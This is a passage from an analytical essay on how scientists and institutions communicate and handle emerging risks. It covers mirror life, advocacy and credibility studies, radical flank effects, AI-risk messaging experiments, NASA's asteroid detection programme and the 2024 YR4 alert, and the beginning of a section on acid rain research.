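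Governments seem to be at an early stage. The warning about mirror life became respectable faster than institutions developed the competence to act on it. RAND published *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) in July and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), an introduction for officials who "might encounter" the idea, in November. The pool of experts is also small. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the fund's director, James Smith, suggested that a newcomer could become a country's policy expert on mirror life within weeks or months.

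### How much the order mattered

In all three cases, some colleagues heard before the public did. The cases differed in how much evidence other scientists could examine when the news broke. In 1974 they had a short letter whose signers admitted ignorance and asked for a pause. In 2024 they had 299 pages on the first day. In October 1983 they had to wait almost eight weeks for the evidence, which gave Sagan's critics an easy complaint about procedure. He could probably have avoided that complaint and kept most of the publicity by waiting until December.

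Telling colleagues first suited recombinant DNA because the colleagues were doing the experiments and could stop the next day without anybody's permission. Atmospheric scientists could not reduce the number of nuclear warheads, so Sagan had to persuade voters and politicians, and losing some goodwill among scientists may have been acceptable. It is much less clear what he gained. The Reagan administration kept its policy, and the later cuts in nuclear arsenals had many other causes.

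The three warnings also threatened different interests. Berg's colleagues wanted to get back to work, so they had a strong reason to agree on rules quickly. Nuclear winter cast doubt on the American military build-up and Teller's missile defences, so it would have drawn powerful opponents whichever publication came first. Mirror bacteria have few defenders. Some of the scientists who warned about them gave up a goal they had worked towards, which makes their warning more credible. But the organism is at least a decade away, so it was easier to give up than an experiment planned for next month.

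The three risks also differ in how easily they can be tested. Biologists could test the hazards of recombinant DNA within a few years, and the results ended most of the argument. Nobody can test nuclear winter, and making a mirror bacterium to see whether it is dangerous would create the very risk that scientists want to avoid. Those two disputes may therefore last much longer, however well the scientists handle their announcements.

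The three cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of warning colleagues or the public first. Comparing warnings about the same risk is more informative. Crutzen and Birks published quietly in 1982, and the Pentagon commissioned a study within a year, which suggests that a warning can reach officials without a celebrity. Mirror life suggests otherwise. Scientists had already warned against it in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus, but the National Science Foundation was still willing to fund work towards mirror cells 27 years later. By the time of the 2024 warning, the technology was much closer. That warning also had a long report, famous signatories and a fund whose staff kept arranging meetings after newspaper coverage had faded.

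## What studies measure about campaigning, credibility and public support

To test how public statements affect a scientist's credibility, researchers invent a scientist, vary what he says in public and ask people how much they trust him. They have run similar experiments on protest groups and on warnings about AI. These experiments can't show what would have happened if Carl Sagan had kept quiet until December 1983. Scientists and campaigners often assume that they must lose respectability to raise public awareness. The studies test that assumption fairly well for the general public, but hardly at all for experts and officials.

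### Scientists who take a position

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed Americans a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, an invented climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a nationally representative sample of 1,235 people. In some versions of the post, Wilson described new evidence or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for action on climate change in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations. The results came out in 2017. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

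Kotcher says in Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* that scientific culture puts "a lot of normative pressure" on scientists to avoid anything resembling advocacy. His experiment suggests that the public is more accepting of it. But Wilson, the scientist in the experiment, advocated only mildly, and people rated all his posts as more scientific than political. He was also an older white man who never criticised a party, and a single Facebook post is easy to ignore.

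The experiment could also have missed a small loss of credibility. The post had at least five versions, so on average no more than about 250 people read each one. Comparing two groups that size reliably detects a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but often misses anything smaller.

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) analysed the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 per cent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political posts were based on real tweets. The table compares each kind of scientist with a politically neutral one.

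| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Public's willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 gave the same main results. Responses also differed by party, which the averages don't show. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones and trusted Republican-leaning scientists less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists, and they rated the most conservative scientists lower, but not as low as Democratic ones. A scientist who speaks only to sympathisers may therefore lose little or no trust.

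The results of the two experiments are compatible, because Wilson recommended policies, while the academics on Twitter identified themselves with a political side. The two can be hard to separate, though. In a further test with economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that merely sharing research on a politically charged subject reduced the sharer's credibility with readers whose views it contradicted. Warning about a technology probably harms a scientist's credibility little while neither party has a position on it, and more once one does. Sagan tied his warning to an argument about nuclear arsenals when they were already a partisan issue.

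Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment found. Many said they hesitated to share political views online. Some scientists may therefore be keeping quiet about risks to avoid a penalty from the public that is smaller than they expect.

### Radicals and moderates in the same movement

A group that blocks roads may also affect public support for an allied group that only lobbies. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this influence the radical flank effect, and it can help or harm the moderates. In 1984 he published a study of outside funding for American civil rights organisations. His later book covers seven of these organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

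Haines found that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, generally fell after 1965. He concluded that radicals had made white donors more willing to fund moderate groups, and that there had been no financial "white backlash". He also pointed out that laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 met the moderates' old demands during a crisis that the radicals had intensified.

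The evidence does not fully support Haines's conclusion that radicals increased donations to moderate groups. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46 per cent of the income figures are estimated or missing. Haines credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with frightening officials into reform, but neither is among the seven groups he studied. Donations to the whole movement also rose sharply in the 1960s, and the moderates might have received much of that money without any radicals.

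An experiment can rule out that explanation. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked people to read about two groups in the same movement. One group used either peaceful or violent and destructive tactics, and made either moderate or radical demands. The other was always the same moderate group. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about animal rights groups, and in the second, 1,656 read about climate groups. The climate group that varied wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in homes and cars over 15 years or, in the radical version, to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The table gives average support for the unchanged moderate climate group on a 100-point scale.

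| Other group's demands | Other group is peaceful | Other group damages property and throws stones |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 3.8 points on average, while radical demands made no significant difference. Simpson and colleagues argue that people who had just read about stone-throwing saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast, identified with it more and so supported it more. They measured these attitudes but did not manipulate them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

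The effect is small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. About 54 per cent of the time, a random reader of the violent version would support the moderates more than a random reader of the peaceful version would. The radicals also lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for the moderates by 0.24.

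### A week on the motorway

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. The research group Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people beforehand and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

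The annual United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, and there was no comparison group of people unexposed to the protests. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which the conference would presumably have affected too. This is some evidence against the conference as the explanation, but people who followed environmental news more closely that fortnight might have both heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth, without one causing the other. Asking about both groups in the survey could also have sharpened the contrast between them.

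Even on a favourable reading, the protest explains only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points of the total 0.06-point rise.

### When the effect is negative

A radical flank can also harm the moderates if the public sees the movement as a single group and blames everyone in it. Psychologists call this assimilation, the opposite of contrast. Simpson and colleagues found slight evidence of assimilation in their climate experiment, but contrast had the larger effect. They acknowledge that their design favoured contrast because people read about the two groups in quick succession.

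Other large studies have been less encouraging. In France, a preregistered experiment with 8,001 people, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, compared a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Extreme protest also did not increase support for a more moderate group. These results conflict with the American experiments, which found no harm to policy support, and with two smaller studies in Australia and Britain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that in those studies, with 178 students and 511 adults, extreme protest reduced support for the activists but not for their wider cause.

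*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such disagreements. Laboratory studies mostly use invented groups and record a first reaction, which may be mostly annoyance, whereas people hear about real groups repeatedly and may get used to them. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which organises authorised marches. In the 30 days after heavier coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, attitudes to Fridays for Future improved in articles and in comments on left-leaning news sites, but worsened in comments on right-leaning sites. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and the effect became negative in comments on left-leaning sites. People who comment on news sites are not typical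 of the public, but the pattern suggests that averages can hide opposite reactions. Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, had found no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

Moderates can influence which way the effect goes. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which moderate climate activists gained public support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. Opponents can try to link moderates to radicals, as when a Conservative minister in Britain called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

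A positive effect is therefore most likely when the groups differ in tactics, the public can tell them apart, and the moderates make clear that they are separate. Social Change Lab thinks it plausible that the effect works best in large movements, where the factions are easier to distinguish. This is a reason for caution about expecting it in AI, where the protest groups are small and new. If most people have never heard of a moderate organisation working on AI risk, a blockade may give them their first impression of the whole cause.

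### Fame without a message

Just Stop Oil also shows that a group may become well known without teaching people much about the risk. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that British newspapers mentioned the group far more than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth for three years. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, which was not nationally representative, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could give a reasonably accurate description of its demand, an end to new licences for oil and gas extraction. In a separate survey, 16 per cent of the public viewed the group favourably.

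The press became less interested in why the activists were protesting. In April 2022, the *Guardian*, a newspaper with some sympathy for the cause, mentioned the group in 27 articles, and 19 of them stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, 2 of 34 did.

The protests may still have made oil and gas licences more prominent. The number of articles on licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil, although the government was also promoting new licences at the time. Public opinion moved against a ban that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, but had roughly returned to its earlier level by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the temporary shift, since so few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. They conclude that the group was neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion on climate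 policy.

A self-published British trial, Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, found a similar pattern. People who read an article about disruptive protest were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more likely to support environmental policies, but less likely to call themselves environmentalists.

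These results make the supposed trade-off between attention and respectability look more like a division of labour between groups. The radical group gains attention but loses respectability, while another group may keep its respectability or even gain a little. An individual scientist cannot divide the roles this way, because the person who gives the television interview also needs the respect of colleagues.

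### Warnings about AI

Some critics argue that talk about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, distracts people from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines increased their concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms.

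Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments support this modest claim. A person can worry about both during a survey, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. The critics' complaint is partly about committees, newspapers and research grants, and showing headlines to individuals cannot test the effects on those.

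A different objection is that warnings of extinction fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. To find out what works better, the study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

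This method is good for ranking messages but provides little evidence of their absolute strength. Even if all 18 messages moved people to act, one theme would still come last. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one could lower the whole theme's ranking, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that this happened to mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they measured people's preferences rather than their actions. In their focus groups, however, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

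Social Change Lab has since studied action more directly. In a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it asked for $52,750 to run message experiments and publicise the results. In March 2026 the group published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded at least some behaviour. Extinction did badly in both the British trial and the American study, but the most effective theme differed, possibly because the American study had not tested environmental harms.

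Catastrophic risks may lose people's attention more because people describe them abstractly than because the danger is so large. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from the news. Evidently, a story about a particular victim can hold people's attention on a catastrophic risk.

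Campaigners who switch to jobs and children would also be accepting some narrowing of the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public demand for action on everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. None of these experiments tests whether it would. A government could respond to a campaign about children by requiring age checks on chatbots and do nothing more.

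### From survey answers to decisions

Most of these studies record what members of the public say shortly after reading something. Haines is the main exception. He measured private donations, but different people decide research budgets. Even answers about policy can vary with the wording of the question. In Berglund and colleagues' 2023 survey, 29 per cent of people favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road. A majority approved of the actual sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists, which ran to several years, when a 2024 survey asked about them.

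Policy can also change when public opinion does not. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won its demand. The Labour government has pursued a ban on new oil and gas licences, though the group remained as unpopular as before. Labour had supported a ban before taking office, and Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the protests.

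The largest gap in this research concerns the people who decide whether a new field is accepted. Alabrese and colleagues came closest to filling it, because besides the public they tested 135 journalists, who control part of a scientist's access to an audience. The journalists were 40 per cent less likely to put an opinion piece in a newsletter if it came from a Republican scientist than if it came from a neutral one. For a Democratic scientist they were 2 per cent less likely, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also asked 128 scientists about the penalty they expected and what they considered acceptable, but did not ask them to judge a colleague's paper.

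So these experiments cannot show whether publicity harmed Sagan with the members of the National Academy of Sciences who voted against him, or Drexler with the chemists who reviewed grant proposals. Researchers could test for such an effect by sending referees the same proposal from invented applicants, half of them described as having campaigned in public. This might not work in a small field, where the referees would probably notice that they had never met the applicant.

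## What makes an institution competent to handle a risk: asteroid impacts

Judging whether an institution is competent to handle a risk means looking at its budgets, staff and results. In 2014 and again in 2025, NASA's own auditors examined these for the agency's search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Asteroids are a natural danger, not a technological one, but the astronomers who warned about them, like other campaigners, needed an institution with a mandate, money, staff, access to evidence and the power to act on it. NASA acquired these at very different times, and some of them only in part.

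### The mandate

According to *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, a November 2000 Los Angeles Times editorial, the first obstacle American astronomers faced was what they called "the giggle factor", people's tendency to snicker at warnings about asteroids. Most scientific interest in the danger dates from 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues argued that an impact had caused the mass extinction that ended the dinosaurs. But Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House science committee that in the early 1990s hardly anybody outside the committee had supported doing something about the danger.

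David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, chaired the study that Congress requested, which quantified the danger and produced the Spaceguard Survey report of 1992. In *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, Morrison (2005) explains that the risk is how often an impact happens multiplied by how many people it would kill. An asteroid more than one or two kilometres across would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide, and one hits Earth once or twice in a million years. If this happens twice in a million years and kills half of humanity each time, each person's risk of dying is one in a million per year, about the same as on a return flight. But unlike plane crashes, asteroids kill almost nobody in a typical century.

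Morrison's group proposed finding the large asteroids one by one. The asteroids' orbits are stable enough for astronomers to predict them decades ahead, so a complete list would show whether any of them was on course to hit the Earth. People wanted to know whether something was going to hit them, and the survey would let astronomers answer nearly the same question, limited to the asteroids that would do the most damage.

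In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of asteroids larger than one kilometre within ten years, and spent about $3 million a year on it. By 2014 the agency had found about 95 per cent of them.

In 2005 Congress gave NASA the harder goal of finding 90 per cent of the asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, and added warning of impacts to the agency's legal purposes. An asteroid of that size would release around 150 megatons, ten times as much as the BRAVO bomb, and could devastate a region. But Morrison estimated that a search for these smaller asteroids would cost at least ten times as much as the existing survey and address a risk at least ten times smaller. Congress provided no money for the new goal.

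### The money

In most of the five years after the law passed, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters spent on travel. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) traces how spending grew afterward. Casey Dreier is chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

The table gives his figures up to 2019. The 2023 figure comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The 2026 figure is a minimum because it covers only the NEO Surveyor space telescope. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, Congress gave the telescope more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

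| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 |
| 2014 | 40.5 |
| 2019 | 157 |
| 2023 | 135.5 |
| 2026 | at least 300 |

Dreier points out that the arguments for looking for asteroids were the same in 2019 as in 2005, so he looks to politics to explain the increase in funding. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and soon afterwards chose an asteroid as their destination. In the same budget request it proposed raising the search budget from $3.8 million to about $20 million, partly because asteroids "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". The request for 2014 contained the next big increase, to $40 million. NASA now wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and it first had to find a suitable one.

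The third increase paid for a spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). Congress began funding it in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. The Maryland laboratory that managed the project was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to run, which Dreier thinks probably explains Congress's sudden interest.

Dreier has good evidence for his explanations of the first two increases, because NASA gave these reasons in its own budget requests. He infers the reason for the third from its timing. He also acknowledges that a National Research Council report from early 2010 helped by setting out what more money could achieve.

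The White House had already settled its request for 2014 when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. The meteor therefore did not prompt the request, though it would be a more obvious cause. Congress granted the request in full, and the meteor might have helped, but Congress had also granted the two previous requests in full.

The size of the danger cannot explain the growth in spending either. By the time NASA was spending $157 million a year, astronomers had found nearly all the asteroids that could cause a worldwide famine, so the remaining risk was much smaller than when the budget was $3 million. NASA dropped both plans to send astronauts to an asteroid but kept funding the search. Respectable reports seem to have mattered mainly because officials could cite them once they had another reason to spend.

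### The staff

The budget grew tenfold between 2009 and 2014, but one official still ran the whole programme. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) describes this official overseeing 64 grants and other awards in 2013, with a large influence on every stage of an award. The auditors thought this increased the risk of error or fraud. They also criticised a $6.5 million grant to LINEAR, a pair of telescopes in New Mexico. LINEAR had been the most successful survey in the early 2000s, but its ability to find asteroids had since declined steeply.

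The auditors recommended a formal programme with enough staff, and NASA used their report to justify creating a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. When the auditors returned in 2025, they again found only one full-time federal employee, supported by one contractor and several part-time staff whose combined hours equalled about three full-time jobs. The office was supposed to oversee 42 actions under NASA's planetary defence plan, and officials in some of the other departments involved did not know which tasks were theirs.

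The comparison makes the lack of progress look a little worse than it was. The office had averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents since 2016, and according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, it had just returned to one full-time employee because its first head retired. Most of the people who find asteroids and calculate their orbits work outside the office, at observatories and research centres that NASA funds. The office lacked people to plan the work and argue for it inside the agency.

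The NASA Office of Inspector General thought part of the trouble was that planetary defence is an applied science in a division that mostly explores planets. It competes for money with projects such as the Mars rovers, and many scientists regard it as less valuable. Two internal reviews in 2023 reached similar conclusions. NASA never released the first because of expected resistance from its leadership, and in March 2025 it announced that it was closing the office that wrote the review. The second proposed new posts, but NASA had not acted on it by January 2025.

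Dreier's account suggests another reason the money grew so much faster than the staff. A spacecraft brings work to a laboratory and contractors, which have members of Congress to speak for them, whereas probably nobody outside NASA gains much from a deputy planetary defence officer.

### The evidence

By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent of the asteroids at least 140 metres across, half of the 90 per cent the law had required by 2020. The auditors compare this with 24 per cent in September 2014, although they reported about 10 per cent at the time. The lower figure probably rests on a different estimate of how many such asteroids exist, which NASA has to infer from those its telescopes find.

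The share found rose from 24 to 45 per cent in under eleven years, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate NASA would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s, and perhaps later, since the last asteroids in a survey are the hardest to find. NEO Surveyor, a new telescope, should speed this up. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off, which is a better guide to their size than visible light, because a small, pale asteroid can reflect as much light as a large, dark one. It will also see asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun, which telescopes on the ground usually miss.

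NASA expects to reach the 90 per cent goal 10 to 12 years after NEO Surveyor starts operating. The launch is due by June 2028, so NASA would reach the goal around 2040, twenty years late. Part of the delay came from attempts to save money. In 2023, for example, the project needed $174.2 million but received $90 million. The shortfalls pushed the launch back from 2026 to 2028 and helped raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

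NASA estimates that an asteroid of at least 140 metres hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years. If about half of these asteroids are still unfound during the twenty-year delay, the chance that one of the unfound ones hits the Earth in that time is about 1 in 500 (20 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 2). Most impacts of this size would cause few or no deaths, because they would happen far from any city. Even so, most people would not want to take a risk this large to save a few hundred million dollars.

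### The alarm over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4. Three groups, one in California and two in Italy, separately calculated that it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA later commissioned a review of how everybody had responded. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, draws on interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails, and gives these odds:

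| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

When an asteroid is going to pass fairly close to the Earth, it is normal for the estimated chance of impact to climb for weeks and then collapse, though this can look like a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and lies on that line, so the chance of a hit is 12,700 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. With a few more observations, the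 line shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, so the chance drops to almost nothing.

NASA's rules require it to notify other parts of the government once an asteroid wider than 10 metres has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* describes odds that high for an asteroid of this size as a one-in-50-year event. NASA's planetary defence office sent its emails, which included the line "This is not an exercise", on the evening of 28 January. The warning network, which links observatories in about 30 countries, notified the United Nations the next day, and the UN passed the notice to its member states on 30 January. Nobody had used this international procedure before except in exercises.

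The European Space Agency advised its partners to stick to known facts and to point out that a 1 per cent chance of impact was also a 99 per cent chance of a miss. NASA said less at first, because it did not want to dramatise something that would probably come to nothing. It also asked others not to publish maps of where the asteroid might hit, since a map leaves out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would pass harmlessly. An amateur published a fairly accurate one anyway. Then a newspaper redrew it with the impact zone crossing several more countries, and some smaller papers copied the error. An official map might have been harder to distort, though it would have had far more readers.

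Specialists also tried to predict how the odds would change. Davide Farnocchia, who calculated orbits for NASA, warned in January that the odds would probably pass 1 per cent. On 4 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) discussed a forecast that they would probably drop below 0.1 per cent but might exceed 20 per cent in the worst case. An official who has seen such a forecast is less likely to mistake a rise in the odds for a new danger or a fall for an error. In 2000, by contrast, the Los Angeles Times described a similar revision as NASA's second "reversal" of a prediction in two years.

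Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success" and reports that most news coverage was accurate. But NASA was reviewing its own work, and it judged the message by reading articles, including how much credit they gave NASA. It did not ask the public what they had understood.

The review describes the technical failures more frankly. Radar could probably have ruled out an impact within days, but the asteroid soon moved out of range of the only suitable radar still working, which is in California. The much more powerful radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but its astronomers had not heard of the danger. When wildfires closed NASA's laboratory in California on 8 January, the American calculations continued largely because Farnocchia could work from home in Idaho. There is good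 reason to have three groups, since the two in Italy could have continued without him.

The asteroid also had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out. The asteroid's path had not changed, but the observations allowed NASA to predict it more precisely (NASA, 2026). *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives the latest estimate of its size, about 61 metres. That is well below the 140-metre threshold in the law, so NASA could have fully met its legal goal without knowing about this asteroid.

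### The power to act

The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that would have hit it will miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second, the asteroid will be about 3,000 kilometres from its expected position ten years later. A push along its direction of travel also changes how long each orbit takes, which can roughly triple that distance and turn a direct hit into a miss. With one year's warning, the same push would move the asteroid about a tenth as far, so the ability to deflect one depends heavily on early evidence.

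NASA tested this method in September 2022 by crashing the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid was a threat. Astronomers measured the effect by timing the orbit, which had taken nearly twelve hours and became about half an hour shorter. The test showed that people can move an asteroid, but this was a single test on a target that NASA had chosen years in advance.

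2024 YR4 would have been a harder case. A NASA team found that a spacecraft could in theory launch in December 2025 to inspect it, but the engineer who led the analysis said nobody could currently prepare a mission that fast. A specialist quoted in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* called deflecting or destroying the asteroid "not infeasible", but said there would have been no room for error. The advisory group of space agencies that plans such missions decided in February 2025 to wait for better data before recommending anything. This was sensible, since waiting until the end of April would have lost little time.

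That group can only make recommendations, and it is unclear who would order a deflection. Morrison described the problem in 2005. If an asteroid is heading for country A, a gradual push moves the expected point of impact across countries B, C and D before moving it off the Earth. If the push fails halfway, the asteroid hits a country that was not originally in danger, and its government may not have agreed to the attempt. The DART test did not resolve this problem.

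Money may also run short again. The auditors found no planned missions to find or deflect asteroids after NEO Surveyor, and expected funding to drop after 2027. Dreier (2026) reports in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* that the White House wants to cut NASA's science spending by 46 per cent. House appropriators rejected the deep cuts, and their committee's report includes at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

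### Why asteroids are an easy case

Few risks are as easy to count as asteroid impacts. Each asteroid has an orbit, and once astronomers have calculated it precisely enough, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century. The government institutes that test AI models have no comparable list of hazards to check one by one.

No industry profits from asteroids, so no company has paid for research to cast doubt on the danger. NASA also has less of a conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission, which judged the danger of fallout from its own bombs. If anything, NASA has a reason to exaggerate, because a threatening asteroid would help it argue for a larger budget. But the observations are public, and European groups make their own calculations, so they would soon catch an exaggeration.

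Success is also visible in the share of asteroids found, which showed Congress and the auditors exactly how far behind NASA was. The number of impacts is useless for measuring success, because there would almost certainly have been no more large impacts if NASA had done nothing since 1998.

NASA's search for dangerous asteroids also has public support. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for them should be a top priority for the agency. The question was about NASA's priorities, not the country's, so it does not show that asteroids matter much to people compared with other issues. People can sincerely support the search without paying attention to how it is staffed.

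## When research delays action and when it speeds it: acid rain and the ozone layer

Unlike the discovery of an asteroid, the warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer implied that power companies and chemical manufacturers would have to make costly changes to how they worked. Both dangers reached American politics in the 1970s, and the government paid for years of research on each. Congress did not pass national controls on acid rain until 1990, ten years after it ordered the research. But American regulators restricted the chemicals suspected of damaging ozone in 1978, four years after the first scientific paper about them, and an international treaty followed in 1987.

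### The ten-year acid rain programme

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form sulphuric and nitric acid. Rain, snow and dry particles carry the acid to the ground, often hundreds of kilometres downwind. There it can kill fish in lakes whose surrounding soil and rock cannot neutralise it.

Many of the damaged lakes were in the north-eastern United States and Canada, while much of the sulphur came from power stations in the Midwest. The states that would pay most for controls would therefore not gain most from them. President Carter recommended a ten-year research programme in August 1979, and Congress wrote it into law in June 1980, according to the National Academies. The programme became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP).

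The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* describes NAPAP as a half-billion-dollar effort. The power companies' trade association predicted that the 1990 legislation would cost its industry up to $4.5 billion a year, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2010), a campaign group that supported the controls. On those figures, NAPAP's ten years of research cost as much as about six weeks of controls, so research was a cheap alternative for anyone who wanted to delay controls.

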